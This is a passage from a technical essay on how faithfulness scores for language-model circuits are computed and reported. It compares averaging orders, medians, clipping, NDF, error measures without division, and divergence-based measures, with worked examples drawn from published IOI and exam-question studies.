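The argument also assumes that the recovered amount doesn't vanish along with the gap. When the gap is zero, the recovered amount equals the raw error, so the argument depends on how fast raw errors shrink as gaps do. As the previous section described, Wu and colleagues found that smaller gaps tend to come with smaller raw errors, but a rank correlation can't distinguish between three cases. If the raw error shrinks in proportion to the gap, the scores stay bounded. If it shrinks like the square root of the gap, the mean exists but the variance is infinite, so the average settles slowly. If it levels off above zero, there is no finite mean.

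### Evidence from names and exam questions

In 2024, Miller and colleagues tried both orders on the IOI circuit, using an ablation like the original paper's and the plain ratio m(C)/m(M). This ratio divides by the model's own logit difference instead of the gap in the formulas above. Dividing for each sentence and then averaging gave substantially higher percentages than averaging first, the order used for the original 87%.

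The covariance formula implies that the circuit scored higher, on balance, on sentences where the model's own preference for the right name was weaker. A few sentences may account for much of the difference, since some had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

Scores this large are unsurprising without a baseline. GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name in 0.7% of IOI sentences, so some of its logit differences are negative. If the differences are roughly normally distributed with a mean of 3.56, that error rate implies a standard deviation of about 1.45. About 27 sentences in 100,000 would then have a logit difference within 0.01 of zero. On each of those, a circuit with a logit difference of 1 would score above 10,000% or below −10,000%.

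Unlike the choice of ablation, the order of averaging changes only how the score is calculated, because each sentence has the same m(C) and m(M) either way. The order could affect which components are in the circuit only if researchers used the score to choose them.

Wu and Barez found a separate circuit for each prompt and averaged the per-prompt scores at each circuit size. For 1,000 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 50 to 2,000 edges, the average mostly stayed between 0 and 1. For the 152 astronomy questions in MMLU in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with circuits of 500 to 300,000 edges, the average fluctuated so widely that it was hard to tell whether larger circuits were better.

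A single prompt affects the average more in a smaller dataset. To raise the average by 100 percentage points, one astronomy question's score would have to rise by 15,200 points, and one IOI prompt's score by 100,000. But dataset size probably isn't the whole explanation. Small and negative gaps should be more common among the exam questions because their corrupted versions keep the answer options.

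The two experiments also differ in model and range of circuit sizes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gaps. The comparison is good evidence that the mean of ratios can be unusable on exam questions, but not that the ratio of means would have worked. If many of the astronomy questions have negative gaps, as one of the three marketing questions did, the total gap could be small.

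### The case for averaging first

Wu and colleagues argue for the ratio of means partly because of how algorithms find circuits. Methods such as EAP-IG use gradients of the metric to estimate each edge's importance on each prompt, then average the estimates. Because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, this is equivalent to estimating each edge's importance for the metric summed over the prompts. The algorithm therefore searches for the edges responsible for the model's total behaviour, and the ratio of means measures how much of that total the circuit recovers.

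Wu and colleagues concede that researchers could instead divide each prompt's metric by its gap before computing the gradients, so that the search matches the mean of ratios. The argument by itself therefore shows only that the search and the evaluation should use the same weighting.

However, dividing by the gap during the search can make the circuit itself unstable. In the three-prompt example, it would multiply the importance estimates from the third prompt by 10 and those from the other two by 0.25. The choice of edges could then depend mainly on a prompt where changing the decisive information hardly affects the model.

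The argument doesn't apply to Wu and Barez's experiments, where every question has its own circuit. Wu and Barez want to know how well a search method does across individual questions, and no single circuit is supposed to recover the total. Weighting each question equally is reasonable for that purpose, even though the quotient is a poor quantity to average.

Wu and colleagues also argue that a dataset score should be more lenient towards prompts with small gaps, because they attribute the very poor scores on those prompts to the division itself. The ratio of means does this by adding up the raw errors before dividing. Each of the three errors in the example has size 0.4 and moves the ratio of means by 0.4/8.1, or about 5 percentage points. In the mean of ratios, the errors on the first two prompts lower the score by about 3 points each, while the error on the third raises it by 133 points.

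The measure that Wu and colleagues reject is the average over prompts of the unfaithfulness, |1 − S|, rather than of S itself. In the example it is 140%, and they compare it with the unfaithfulness of the ratio of means, which is 5%. These two measures weight the prompts differently, and they also differ in that errors of opposite sign can cancel in the ratio of means but not in an average of absolute values. Adding the absolute errors and dividing by the total gap prevents the cancellation and gives 1.2/8.1, or 15%. Most of the drop from 140% to 5% therefore comes from the weighting, which Wu and colleagues defend. The rest comes from cancellation, which their argument doesn't justify.

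### What weighting by the gap leaves out

The ratio of means weights each prompt by its gap, so a few prompts with large gaps can dominate the result. Suppose 10 prompts have a gap of 10 logits and the circuit matches the model perfectly on them, while 90 prompts have a gap of 1 logit and the circuit recovers none of it. The ratio of means is 100/190, or 53%, although the circuit fails on 90% of the prompts. The mean of ratios is 10%, which better describes how often the circuit works.

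The leniency that Wu and colleagues recommend is hard to defend here. A gap of 1 logit multiplies the odds of the right answer by 2.7, so the circuit misses a real effect on those 90 prompts.

This could easily happen if gaps differ between types of sentence. In the same paper, Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence templates of the same task. The subject–verb agreement templates fell into two groups, and the circuits of one group shared almost no edges with those of the other. If one group has much larger gaps, a ratio of means over both groups will mainly measure how well the circuit works on that group.

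One solution is to average within each template first and then weight the templates equally. Each template's gap is then an average over many prompts, so it is less likely to be tiny by chance, and templates with large gaps don't dominate the score. Bertolazzi and colleagues average this way when they test an error-detection circuit on eight templates, and they report the average score with a measure of the spread. For example, a circuit of 49 edges in Qwen-2.5-1.5B scored 78.6% ± 7.5% on errors in the arithmetic result.

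The choice of metric also affects the weights. Suppose two prompts have a baseline of 0, and the model's logit difference is 8 on the first and 4 on the second. If the metric is the logit difference, the first prompt has twice the weight of the second. If the metric is the probability difference and only two answers are possible, the gaps are 0.999 and 0.964, so the prompts count almost equally. Two papers that both average first can therefore weight the same prompts quite differently.

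### The median

A third choice is the median of the per-prompt scores. It is 90% in the three-prompt example, and it would still be 90% if the third prompt scored 50,000%. The median is also useful where the mean doesn't exist, as with the Cauchy distribution, whose median can be estimated more and more closely as the sample grows. Miller and colleagues use medians when they compare ablation methods on the IOI circuit, which keeps sentences with extreme scores from dominating the comparison.

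The median fits one common reason for dividing prompt by prompt, which is that the circuit should capture the model's behaviour on as many examples as possible. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* gives this reason for using a mean of ratios. But one sentence with an enormous score can raise the mean even if the circuit fails on all the others. A median of 90% at least guarantees that half the prompts score 90% or more and half score 90% or less.

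That guarantee is weak, because the median doesn't depend on how far the other scores are from the middle. If all gaps are equal and a circuit scores 100% on 51 prompts and 0% on 49, the median is 100%, while the mean of ratios and the ratio of means are both 51%. The median also gives a prompt with a gap of 0.01 the same weight as one with a gap of 10, so if most gaps are tiny, it mainly reflects trivial errors. It doesn't correct for negative gaps, so a circuit that outperforms the model can be scored as a failure.

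The ratio of means and the median are therefore more useful together than alone. In the example with 10 large gaps and 90 smaller ones, they are 53% and 0%, and the difference shows that the circuit's success is concentrated in a minority of prompts.

### Which order published papers use

Published formulas differ in where they take the average:

| Source | Dataset score |
|---|---|
| The original IOI paper, as Miller and colleagues write its score | ratio of means |
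| Hanna and colleagues, according to Wu and colleagues | ratio of means |
| Wu and Barez, for one circuit that serves a whole dataset | ratio of means |
| Wu and Barez, for a separate circuit on each question | mean of ratios |
| *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* | mean of ratios |
| Nikankin and colleagues, comparing text and images | mean of ratios |

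Citations don't reliably show whether a paper divides for each prompt or averages first. The paper on incremental sentence processing attributes its mean of ratios to Marks and colleagues, and Nikankin and colleagues attribute theirs to Mueller and colleagues. Yet Wu and Barez cite both Marks and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues for a single ratio computed over the whole dataset. Even a formula doesn't fully settle the order, because the code may average at a different point.

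The order could make a large difference to the 348% for garden path sentences. Suppose, as before, that 23 of the 24 sentences scored 100% and one scored about 6,000%. If the gap on that sentence was a hundredth of the gap on each of the others, averaging first would have given 103%. If instead every sentence scored 348%, averaging first would also have given 348%. Publishing the ratio of means for the same sentences would therefore help show whether the circuit overshoots generally or only where the gap is tiny.

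## What can an average near 100% hide?

An average near 100% can hide large errors in opposite directions, because an overshoot on one prompt offsets an undershoot on another. This can happen whether researchers average before dividing or divide for each prompt and then average, even when no gap is small or negative.

### Errors that cancel across prompts

Take two prompts on which the full model beats the baseline by 4 logits:

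| Prompt | Gap | Recovered | Raw error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7.2 | +3.2 | 180% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.8 | −3.2 | 20% |

The mean of ratios is (180% + 20%)/2 = 100%, and the ratio of means is 8/8 = 100%. But the circuit is 3.2 logits away from the model on both prompts, which is 80% of the gap. If the baseline is zero, the model gives the right answer odds of about 55 to 1 on both prompts, while the circuit gives it odds of about 1,300 to 1 on one and 2 to 1 on the other.

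Writing the ratio of means in terms of the raw errors shows why this happens:

ratio of means = 1 + (sum of raw errors) / (sum of gaps).

The ratio of means equals 100% whenever the raw errors sum to zero, however large they are. The mean of ratios equals 100% whenever the errors sum to zero after each is divided by its own gap.

An average near 100% can hide widely varying scores even when many prompts are tested. If half of 10,000 prompts score 180% and half score 20%, the average is 100% and its standard error is only 0.8 percentage points. A paper could truthfully report 100% ± 0.8%, but the ± 0.8% measures the precision of the average, not the spread of the scores.

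The average also depends on the mix of prompts. If three quarters of the prompts were the kind that scores 180%, the same circuit would average 140%.

### The spread behind the 87%

The best-known example of such a spread is the original IOI circuit. In 2024, Miller and colleagues scored it sentence by sentence with the plain ratio m(C)/m(M) and found quite a few extreme outliers. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the scores, was as wide as 50 percentage points.

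A range of 50 points is wide even without the outliers. If it were centred on 87%, it would run from 62% to 112%, with half the sentences outside it. At the model's average logit difference of 3.56, 25 points is about 0.9 logits, which changes the odds between the two names by a factor of 2.4.

The order of the names also affected the score. Call the right answer A and the repeated name B. The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the order ABBA, counting the answer, and the version that begins "When John and Mary" has the order BABA. BABA sentences scored systematically higher, whether Miller and colleagues averaged first or divided for each sentence. The original dataset contains both orders, so its single percentage combines two groups with different scores. If the two groups had equal gaps and scored 97% and 77%, for example, an even mixture would score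 87%.

Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance across prompts as well as a good average. Otherwise, they write, the circuit is "at least partially optimized to balance out" extremely high and low scores. They recommend evaluating the worst case along with the average.

The recommendation is sound, but a wide spread isn't strong evidence of balancing, because errors unrelated to how researchers chose the circuit can also average out. Wu and colleagues found large variation even when each sentence had its own circuit, which can't have been tuned to balance that sentence against others.

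### Small gaps or large errors?

In their 2026 reply, Wu and colleagues attribute the extreme scores mainly to small gaps. Plotting each prompt's signed raw error against its gap can show how far this explains a given spread. S − 1 is the raw error divided by the gap, so it is the slope of the line from the origin to the prompt's point. A prompt with a tiny gap can have a steep line even when its raw error is small. If large errors are cancelling, some points lie far above zero and others far below it at ordinary gaps.

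The next step is to compare prompts with similar gaps. Within such a group the denominators are nearly equal, so differences in score must come from differences in raw error. Here are two imaginary circuits, each tested on two prompts with large gaps and two with small ones:

| Circuit | Gap | Raw errors | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | −0.1 and +0.1 | 97.5% and 102.5% |
| A | 0.05 | −0.1 and +0.1 | −100% and 300% |
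| B | 4 | −3.2 and +3.2 | 20% and 180% |
| B | 0.05 | −0.04 and +0.04 | 20% and 180% |

Both circuits average 100% in each group. Circuit A's scores span a wider range across the four prompts than circuit B's, but circuit A is always within 0.1 logits of the model. Circuit B is off by 3.2 logits on every prompt where the model has a strong preference.

Wu and colleagues already plot raw error against the gap, but they use absolute values. A group of sentences with errors of +0.3 and −0.3 therefore looks the same as a group whose errors are all +0.3, so their plot can show large errors but not whether those errors cancel.

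Small denominators explain the outliers that Miller and colleagues found, but they don't readily explain an interquartile range of 50 points, because that range leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. Suppose, as before, that the model's logit differences are normally distributed with mean 3.56 and standard deviation 1.45, so that half of them lie between about 2.6 and 4.5. If the circuit fell short by the same 0.46 logits on every sentence, the middle half of the scores would run from about 82% to 90%, a range of only 8 points. A constant shortfall would have to be about 3 logits to produce a range of 50 points, and the circuit would then average about 16% instead of 87%. If raw errors shrink with the logit difference, as Wu and colleagues generally found, varying denominators should explain even less of the range. A range of 50 points therefore implies that the raw errors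 differ considerably between sentences.

Tiny denominators don't explain the difference between name orders either, since it remains when Miller and colleagues average before dividing. A difference in the model's average preference between the two orders might contribute. If the circuit fell short by 0.46 on both orders, but the model's average preference were 3 on one and 4.1 on the other, the scores would be 85% and 89%. Comparing the average raw error for each order would show whether this accounts for the whole difference.

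Wu and colleagues found template-specific circuits. Their IOI sentences came from fourteen templates, seven in each name order, which suggests a different explanation, that a fixed set of 26 heads might suit BABA sentences better than ABBA ones. That would be a real limitation of the circuit, though this comparison of templates doesn't test it directly.

Miller and colleagues also found high variation in a measure that involves no division. They tested a published circuit for predicting the next parameter name in a Python docstring (the text describing a function) in a four-layer transformer. The circuit's probability for the correct name varied greatly between prompts. Small gaps can't have caused this, but the full model's probability may vary too, so the variation alone doesn't show that the circuit behaves differently from the model.

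### Choosing a circuit by its average

Cancellation becomes more likely when researchers use the average to choose the circuit. Bertolazzi and colleagues did this in their study of how models detect mistakes in worked sums. For each template, they ranked the edges by the absolute size of their estimated effect and tested the top 100 on 1,000 pairs of prompts. They then added 20 edges at a time and stopped as soon as the mean of ratios fell between 99% and 101%.

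This rule finds a small circuit with a good average, but the average can enter the window at a size where errors happen to balance. Here is an invented search over two equally common types of prompt:

| Edges | Score on type 1 | Score on type 2 | Average score | Average distance from 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120% | 20% | 70% | 50 points |
| 120 | 160% | 24% | 92% | 68 points |
| 140 | 175% | 25% | 100% | 75 points |
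| 160 | 140% | 72% | 106% | 34 points |
| 180 | 105% | 99% | 102% | 3 points |

The search stops at the 140-edge circuit, which is the worst of the five when judged prompt by prompt. It never reaches the 180-edge circuit, which is close to the model on both types of prompt, and would have rejected that circuit anyway because its average is 102%.

Each new size gives the average another chance to fall between 99% and 101%. The largest circuit that Bertolazzi and colleagues found this way has 886 edges, so the search must have tried about 40 sizes. Every accepted circuit scores within that range on the search prompts, so that score is mainly evidence that the search stopped.

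Testing the chosen circuit on new prompts would reveal if scores above and below 100% had cancelled by chance, but it would not reveal systematic cancellation, because a new sample with the same mix of prompt types would average out in the same way. A stopping rule based on the average distance of individual scores from 100% would reject circuits with either kind of cancellation.

The published scores for Phi-3-Mini's 24 circuits all fall between 99.03% and 99.50%, in the lower half of the window, as expected if the average rose gradually and the search stopped soon after it passed 99%. If the average had jumped around, some scores should have landed in the upper half. This is evidence against a lucky jump, but not against cancellation, since an average can rise gradually while high and low scores offset each other.

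Bertolazzi and colleagues kept only the edges that appeared in several templates' circuits, which should remove some edges that the search included by chance. They then combined the resulting circuit for errors in the sum with the one for errors in the final answer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the combined circuit had 249 edges and scored 100.3% ± 0.3% across templates on errors in the sum. This small spread rules out large cancellation between templates. However, each template's score is still an average over many prompts, so errors could cancel within a template.

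### Cancellation within one prompt

Even a score of 100% on a single prompt doesn't mean that the circuit reproduces the model's output. One reason is that omitted components can cancel, as in a toy network by Niels and Iván where one node always adds 1 and another always subtracts 1. Another is that the logit difference leaves out most of the output. Suppose the model and the circuit produce these logits for an IOI sentence, with probabilities that count only the three words shown:

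| Next word | Model's logit | Circuit's logit | Model's probability | Circuit's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 18 | 10 | 98% | 12% |
| John | 14 | 6 | 2% | 0.2% |
| the | 12 | 12 | 0.2% | 88% |

The logit difference between the names is 4 in both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100% with any baseline. But the model would continue with "Mary" and the circuit with "the". Both names' logits are 8 lower in the circuit, and a shift common to both cancels in the subtraction. The metric also leaves out the logit of "the", so no increase in it would change the score.

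The score therefore supports a claim about how the model chooses between the two names, but not the broader claim that the circuit can complete the sentence.

The probability difference for completing years has a similar limitation. It uses only total probabilities, so a circuit that puts all its probability for later years on 99 gets the same score as one that spreads the same amount evenly from 42 to 99.

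To compare whole outputs, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, measured the KL divergence between the circuit's probabilities and the model's. It covers every token and is never negative, so a large error on one prompt can't offset an error on another. They combined 1,000 clean prompts with 1,000 corrupted ones in every possible way, which gave a million pairs for each of three published circuits:

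| Circuit | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Year completion | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

If the model were certain of one word, a divergence of 5.15 (using natural logarithms) would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of about 0.6%. This looks far worse than the original 87%, but the two tests differ in more than their metric. This one replaced edges with values from single corrupted prompts, which for IOI could mention a different place and object as well as different names, so some of the divergence may reflect information that the circuit was never meant to carry.

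The worst cases also hint at what the circuits lack. For the docstring circuit, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one corrupted prompt, with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the clean prompt didn't contain it. A logit difference between two parameters of the clean prompt would miss this error. For IOI, many of the worst pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate components outside the circuit.

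A high divergence doesn't always mean a wrong answer, though. In the ten worst pairs for year completion, the circuit's most likely year still matched the model's. The clean prompt in these pairs typically had a late starting year, such as one ending in 94, while the corrupted prompt's year ended in 01. A starting year ending in 01 allows far more endings, so the two prompts' output distributions are naturally far apart.

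Anyone who reports a worst case also has to decide how many prompts to test, because the maximum can only rise as the sample grows. A high percentile is easier to estimate. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso prove a formula which implies that the sixth-largest value among 1,049 independent prompts has a 95% probability of being at least as high as the true 99th percentile. The formula applies to any measure of error, including the absolute raw error in logits.

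## Do clipped, bounded or unnormalized measures solve the problem?

None of the usual fixes solves every problem. Clipping or bounding the score stops a tiny gap in the denominator from producing percentages in the thousands, but a tiny gap can still make a good circuit look like a failure. Measures that don't divide by the gap avoid this, but they lose either a common scale across tasks or a focus on the task itself.

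### Clipping

The simplest repair is to clip the scores, replacing any above 100% with 100% and any below 0% with 0%. If researchers clip each prompt's score before averaging, no single prompt can dominate the result. With 152 prompts, one prompt can change the average by at most 0.7 percentage points.

Clipping makes a circuit that overshoots look perfectly faithful. It would turn the 348% for garden path sentences into 100%, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the circuit was missing anything.

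Clipping loses less information at the bottom of the scale. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports unclipped scores. It tested 59 circuits found with edge attribution patching, a simpler forerunner of EAP-IG, on the kind of data they came from. Seventeen scored below 30%, including four at or below zero. The paper warns against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from circuits this weak. A clipped score of 0% would support the same warning, but it would hide whether a circuit matched the ablated model or did worse.

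Clipping also limits cancellation, but only if it comes before averaging. The circuit that scored 180% on one prompt and 20% on another averages 100% without clipping. Clipping each score first gives (100% + 20%)/2, or 60%. Clipping the average afterwards leaves it at 100%.

Clipping scores to between 0% and 100% doesn't fix the problems caused by a small or negative gap. If the gap is 0.05 logits, a circuit 0.1 logits below the model scores −100% and one 0.1 logits above it scores 300%. Clipping changes these scores to 0% and 100%, so two circuits equally close to the model get the lowest and highest possible scores. If the gap is negative, a circuit that does worse than the model scores above 100%, and clipping changes that to a perfect 100%.

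### The distance from 100%

Wu and colleagues measure unfaithfulness as |1 − S|, which treats scores of 130% and 70% as equally wrong. It can't be negative, so errors on different prompts can't cancel if researchers compute it for each prompt before averaging. The circuit with scores of 180% and 20% then has an average unfaithfulness of 0.8.

This distance also solves part of the problem with negative gaps. Since |1 − S| is the absolute raw error divided by the absolute gap, the circuit closer to the model gets the lower value on a given prompt, whatever the sign of the gap. But the distance doesn't show that sign, so readers can't tell whether the model did better on the corrupted prompt than on the clean one.

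Small gaps distort this measure as much as before, as with the values of 20 and 80 for sentence 78. Wu and colleagues consider it informative for following a circuit as it grows. This is reasonable for a single prompt, because the gap is fixed and |1 − S| is the absolute raw error in different units.

The distance also discards the direction of the error, which a researcher trying to improve the circuit would need to know.

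### Normalized Deviation Faithfulness

Wu and Barez cap the distance at 1 and subtract it from 1, which gives *Normalized Deviation Faithfulness*, or NDF:

NDF = 1 − min(|raw error / Δ|, 1).

NDF is derived from CMD, the MIB benchmark's measure of distance from the model. NDF is 1 if the circuit matches the model and 0 if the raw error is at least as large as the gap. For scores between 0% and 100%, NDF equals S. Above 100%, NDF falls as fast as S rises, reaching 0 at S = 200%.

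The three marketing questions show how the repairs differ:

| Question | Reported score | Clipped score | Distance from 100% | NDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.15 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.32 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | −1.57 | 0.00 | 2.57 | 0.00 |

NDF avoids the worst result of clipping, a perfect score for the question 1 circuit even though its error is larger than the gap. It also prevents errors on different prompts from cancelling out. Scores of 180% and 20% average 100%, but NDF converts both to 0.2, so their average is also 0.2.

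The main evidence for NDF comes from Wu and Barez, who plotted it alongside the existing score for the first 18 marketing questions and found that it was more stable and showed progress better as they added edges. However, some of this stability is automatic, because NDF must stay between 0 and 1 and so can't swing by thousands of percentage points. Stability alone also doesn't make a measure informative, since one that gave every circuit 0.5 would be perfectly stable.

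A second experiment is more informative because it checks NDF against how much a circuit's features affect gender bias. GPT-2 small tends to prefer one gender after prompts such as "The doctor said that". Wu and Barez found ten circuits for each prompt, one from the prompt itself and nine from paraphrases. On 32 prompts, they compared the circuits with the highest and lowest NDF by setting the gender-related features they found in each to zero. This reduced the model's bias by an average of 0.81 logits for the highest-NDF circuits and 0.23 for the lowest. The reduction per feature was also about five times as large for the highest-NDF circuits, so their advantage didn't come merely from having more of these features.

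So a higher NDF does go with a more useful circuit, at least in this experiment. But the experiment ranks circuits only by NDF, so it doesn't show that S would have ranked them worse. It also uses only prompts on which the model is strongly biased. If the corrupted prompt is "The woman said that", the gap on these prompts is probably large, and S already works well when the gap is large.

### What the bound leaves unsolved

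NDF still depends on the gap. On question 1, the raw error is 0.14 and the gap is 0.12, so NDF is 0. With the gap of 0.43 from question 3, the same error would give 1 − 0.14/0.43, or 0.67.

NDF becomes zero where S becomes extreme. For example, a circuit might fall 0.1 logits short of the model on each of 100 prompts, where the gap it should reproduce is 4 logits on 80 prompts and 0.05 on the other 20. NDF is 0.975 on the 80 prompts and 0 on the 20, so it averages 0.78, although the ratio of means is 97%. Nearly all the loss in NDF comes from the 20 prompts where there is almost nothing for a circuit to reproduce. These zeros are harder to notice than a score of 2,100% because they look like ordinary failures.

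A negative gap is also hard to notice. On question 2, the NDF of 0.68 correctly indicates that the circuit is fairly close to the model. But it doesn't mean that the circuit recovers 68% of what the question adds to the model's performance, because the model does better without the question than with it.

A value of 0 is ambiguous too. Wu and Barez also tested everything outside each circuit, and took the low NDF of these remainders as evidence that the circuits were necessary. A remainder scores 0 if ablating the circuit destroys the behaviour, but also if ablating it strengthens the behaviour by more than the whole gap, which would mean the circuit was suppressing the behaviour. S would distinguish these cases, since it would be near 0% in the first and above 200% in the second.

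Finally, even random circuits have an average NDF above zero, about 0.1 to 0.2 on multiple-choice questions. Wu and Barez explain that the options alone lead the model to spread its logits over the answer labels in some way, so on a few questions even a poor circuit's output is within one gap of the model's. Since NDF can't be negative, nothing offsets these positive scores. If one random circuit in five scored 0.75 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 0.15. An average of 0.2 is therefore poor evidence that a circuit recovers a fifth of the behaviour.

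The floor matters for the paper's main result, that circuits with 1.3% of the model's edges reach an average NDF of about 0.6 on exam questions. For each question, Wu and Barez kept whichever of ten circuits had the highest NDF, and the best of ten noisy scores tends to be high. But selection alone doesn't explain the 0.6, because when they chose the best of ten random circuits for each astronomy question, the average stayed near 0.2 for circuits of up to 50,000 edges, ten times the size of those in the main result.

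### Leaving out prompts

Researchers can also keep the ratio and drop the prompts that make it unstable. If they keep only prompts with a gap of at least 1 logit, an error of 0.1 logits can change a prompt's score by at most 10 percentage points. Such a threshold also removes gaps near zero, so the mean of ratios has a finite expected value if the raw errors do.

The choice of which prompts to keep has to suit the score's denominator. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) looks for circuits that distinguish between token positions and scores them by the plain ratio m(C)/m(M). For year completion, it uses only prompts on which the model predicts a valid year, with 500 examples for finding circuits and 500 for testing them. This filter suits the ratio because m(M) is more likely to be small or negative when the model is wrong.

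The same filter would help much less with a score that subtracts a baseline. The earlier prompt about a war that began in 1302 could pass the filter even though the gap for that prompt is close to zero. Only a threshold on the gap itself would exclude it.

Filtering can remove most of a dataset. For the gender experiment, Wu and Barez kept only prompts where the model gave the stereotypical gender a probability more than 0.5 higher than the other, which left 50 of 986. They then kept the 32 whose best circuit had an NDF above 0.8, so any result from those prompts describes about 3% of the original dataset. They filtered to find biases worth reducing, not to stabilize a ratio, and the 0.5 threshold applies to the model's preference rather than to the gap.

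The remaining prompts may also be easier, since Wu and Barez observe that faithful circuits are easier to find when the model is more confident. Filtering for confident predictions can therefore raise the average score even if every ratio was already stable. Dropping the prompts that the model gets wrong also prevents researchers from checking whether the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes. Overshoots can still cancel undershoots on the prompts that remain.

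### Average error without division

A more direct solution is to avoid division. In 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* defined faithfulness as the absolute or squared difference between the model's metric and the circuit's on each prompt, averaged over prompts. Small or negative gaps can't distort this measure because it doesn't use the gap. Errors of opposite sign also don't cancel, so errors of +3.2 and −3.2 logits have a mean absolute value of 3.2 rather than 0.

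Squaring gives large errors more influence. If a circuit is off by 0.1 on 99 prompts and by 5 on one, the mean absolute error is about 0.15. The mean squared error is 0.26, and the one bad prompt accounts for 0.25 of it. Mean squared error is therefore better for detecting rare failures, and mean absolute error is better for describing the typical error.

Either version is enough to compare circuits within one task. In the same paper, removing edges one after another from published circuits showed that about half the edges in the year-completion circuit, and about a fifth of those in the IOI circuit, could be removed without much change in the error.

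Comparing tasks is harder, because their metrics can have different scales. The paper gives a sense of scale by plotting each circuit's error next to that of an empty circuit. An empty circuit's raw error on a prompt is minus the gap, so this comparison brings the gap back, but only after averaging. One could also divide the two:

relative error = mean |raw error| / mean |Δ|.

Unlike the ratio of means, this ratio still works when positive and negative gaps almost cancel. With gaps of 4 and −3.9 and scores of 90% and 50%, the ratio of means was 1,650%. The absolute raw errors are 0.4 and 1.95 and the absolute gaps add up to 7.9, so the relative error is 2.35/7.9, or about 30%. The denominator is tiny only if the gaps are tiny on nearly all prompts. But prompts with large gaps still count for more, as they do in the ratio of means.

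Ignoring the size of the errors doesn't work as well. The paper's equivalence test measures only how often the circuit scores higher than the model, and a circuit passes if this happens on roughly 40% to 60% of prompts. All four circuits from trained models failed, including the one for IOI. This shows that each circuit's score tends to fall on one side of the model's, but not how far apart the scores are. A circuit that was always 0.001 logits too low would fail, while one that was 3.2 logits too high on half the prompts and 3.2 too low on the rest would pass.

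### Comparing answers

Another option is to count how often the circuit and the model choose the same next token. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* calls this *hard faithfulness* and describes it as closer to actual behaviour than the ratio. Each prompt counts as a match or a mismatch, so there is no denominator to distort the score, and errors on different prompts can't cancel out.

However, the count ignores the size of the error. If the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 0.1, they may still agree on the answer. If the model's is 0.05 and the circuit's is −0.05, they disagree, although the error is only 0.1. The count can also be too strict for year completion, because a circuit that predicts 1745 when the model predicts 1743 is marked as a mismatch even if both years are valid.

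Measures that replace the ratio still depend on the ablation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) scored circuits by accuracy on a copying task, in which a model given a sequence such as "A B C D A B C" should continue with "D". They tested each circuit once with only its chosen edges intact, and once with every outgoing edge intact from any node where a chosen edge began. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher in the second test.

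### Comparing whole outputs

The KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs doesn't depend on the gap either. But it has no upper limit, so it's hard to say how bad a value of 5 is or to compare values across tasks.

KL divergence can even become infinite. It uses the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability for a token and the circuit's, so this happens if the circuit gives zero probability to a token whose probability under the model is above zero. In theory no token has a probability of exactly zero, but computers round extremely small numbers to zero. Wu and colleagues ran into this with Pythia-160M and left KL divergence out of their main results, although their experiments with it supported the same conclusions. Computing the logarithms directly from the logits avoids the rounding.

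*Circuit Compositions*, also from 2024, rejects KL divergence for comparisons across tasks because it is unbounded, and uses a normalized *Jensen–Shannon divergence* instead. Jensen–Shannon divergence is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. The average gives every token at least half the probability that either distribution gives it, so the ratio of a token's original probability to its average probability can't exceed 2, and the divergence can't exceed ln 2. The paper divides by ln 2 to get a scale from 0 to 1, then reports 1 minus the result, so that 1 is best.

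A measure of the whole output can detect failures that S misses. In the earlier example, the circuit scored 100% on logit difference even though the model continued with "Mary" and the circuit with "the". Computed over the same three words, this measure gives the circuit a score of about 0.29.

But it can also miss a failure at the task. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 9.8% and "John" 0.2%, with the remaining 90% on other words. A circuit that swaps these two probabilities and matches the model everywhere else still scores 0.91, even though it favors "John" over "Mary".

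*Circuit Compositions* reports an example from a small model trained to edit strings. The circuit for copying a string scored 0.64 on a task that swaps the first and last symbols. Most of the output is the same in both tasks, and on the tokens that differ, the circuit scored only 0.01. Comparing only the tokens that matter focuses the score on the task again, but researchers have to decide which tokens those are, much as they do with a logit difference.

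### The repairs compared

In this table, researchers apply each measure to individual prompts and then average the results. Filtering means keeping only prompts whose gap is above a positive threshold and scoring them with S.

| Measure | Small gap | Negative gap | Overshoot | Cancellation across prompts | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped S | Limited to 0% or 100%, but still misleading | Still reverses the scale | Looks perfect | Reduced | How far scores lie outside the range |
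| Distance from 100% | Still produces extreme values | Ranking corrected, sign hidden | Penalized | Prevented | Direction of the error |
| NDF | Pushes scores to 0 | Ranking corrected, sign hidden | Penalized | Prevented | Direction, and the size of large errors |
| Filtering by gap | Removed | Removed | Still above 100% | Still possible | Any claim about the excluded prompts |
| Mean absolute or squared error | No effect | No effect | Penalized | Prevented | A common scale across tasks |
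| Agreement on the next token | No effect | No effect | Ignored unless the answer changes | Prevented | Size of the error |
| KL divergence | No effect | No effect | Penalized if the probabilities change | Prevented | An upper limit and a focus on the task |
| 1 − normalized Jensen–Shannon divergence | No effect | No effect | Penalized if the probabilities change | Prevented | A focus on the task |

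## How should the score be reported so that a reader can judge it?

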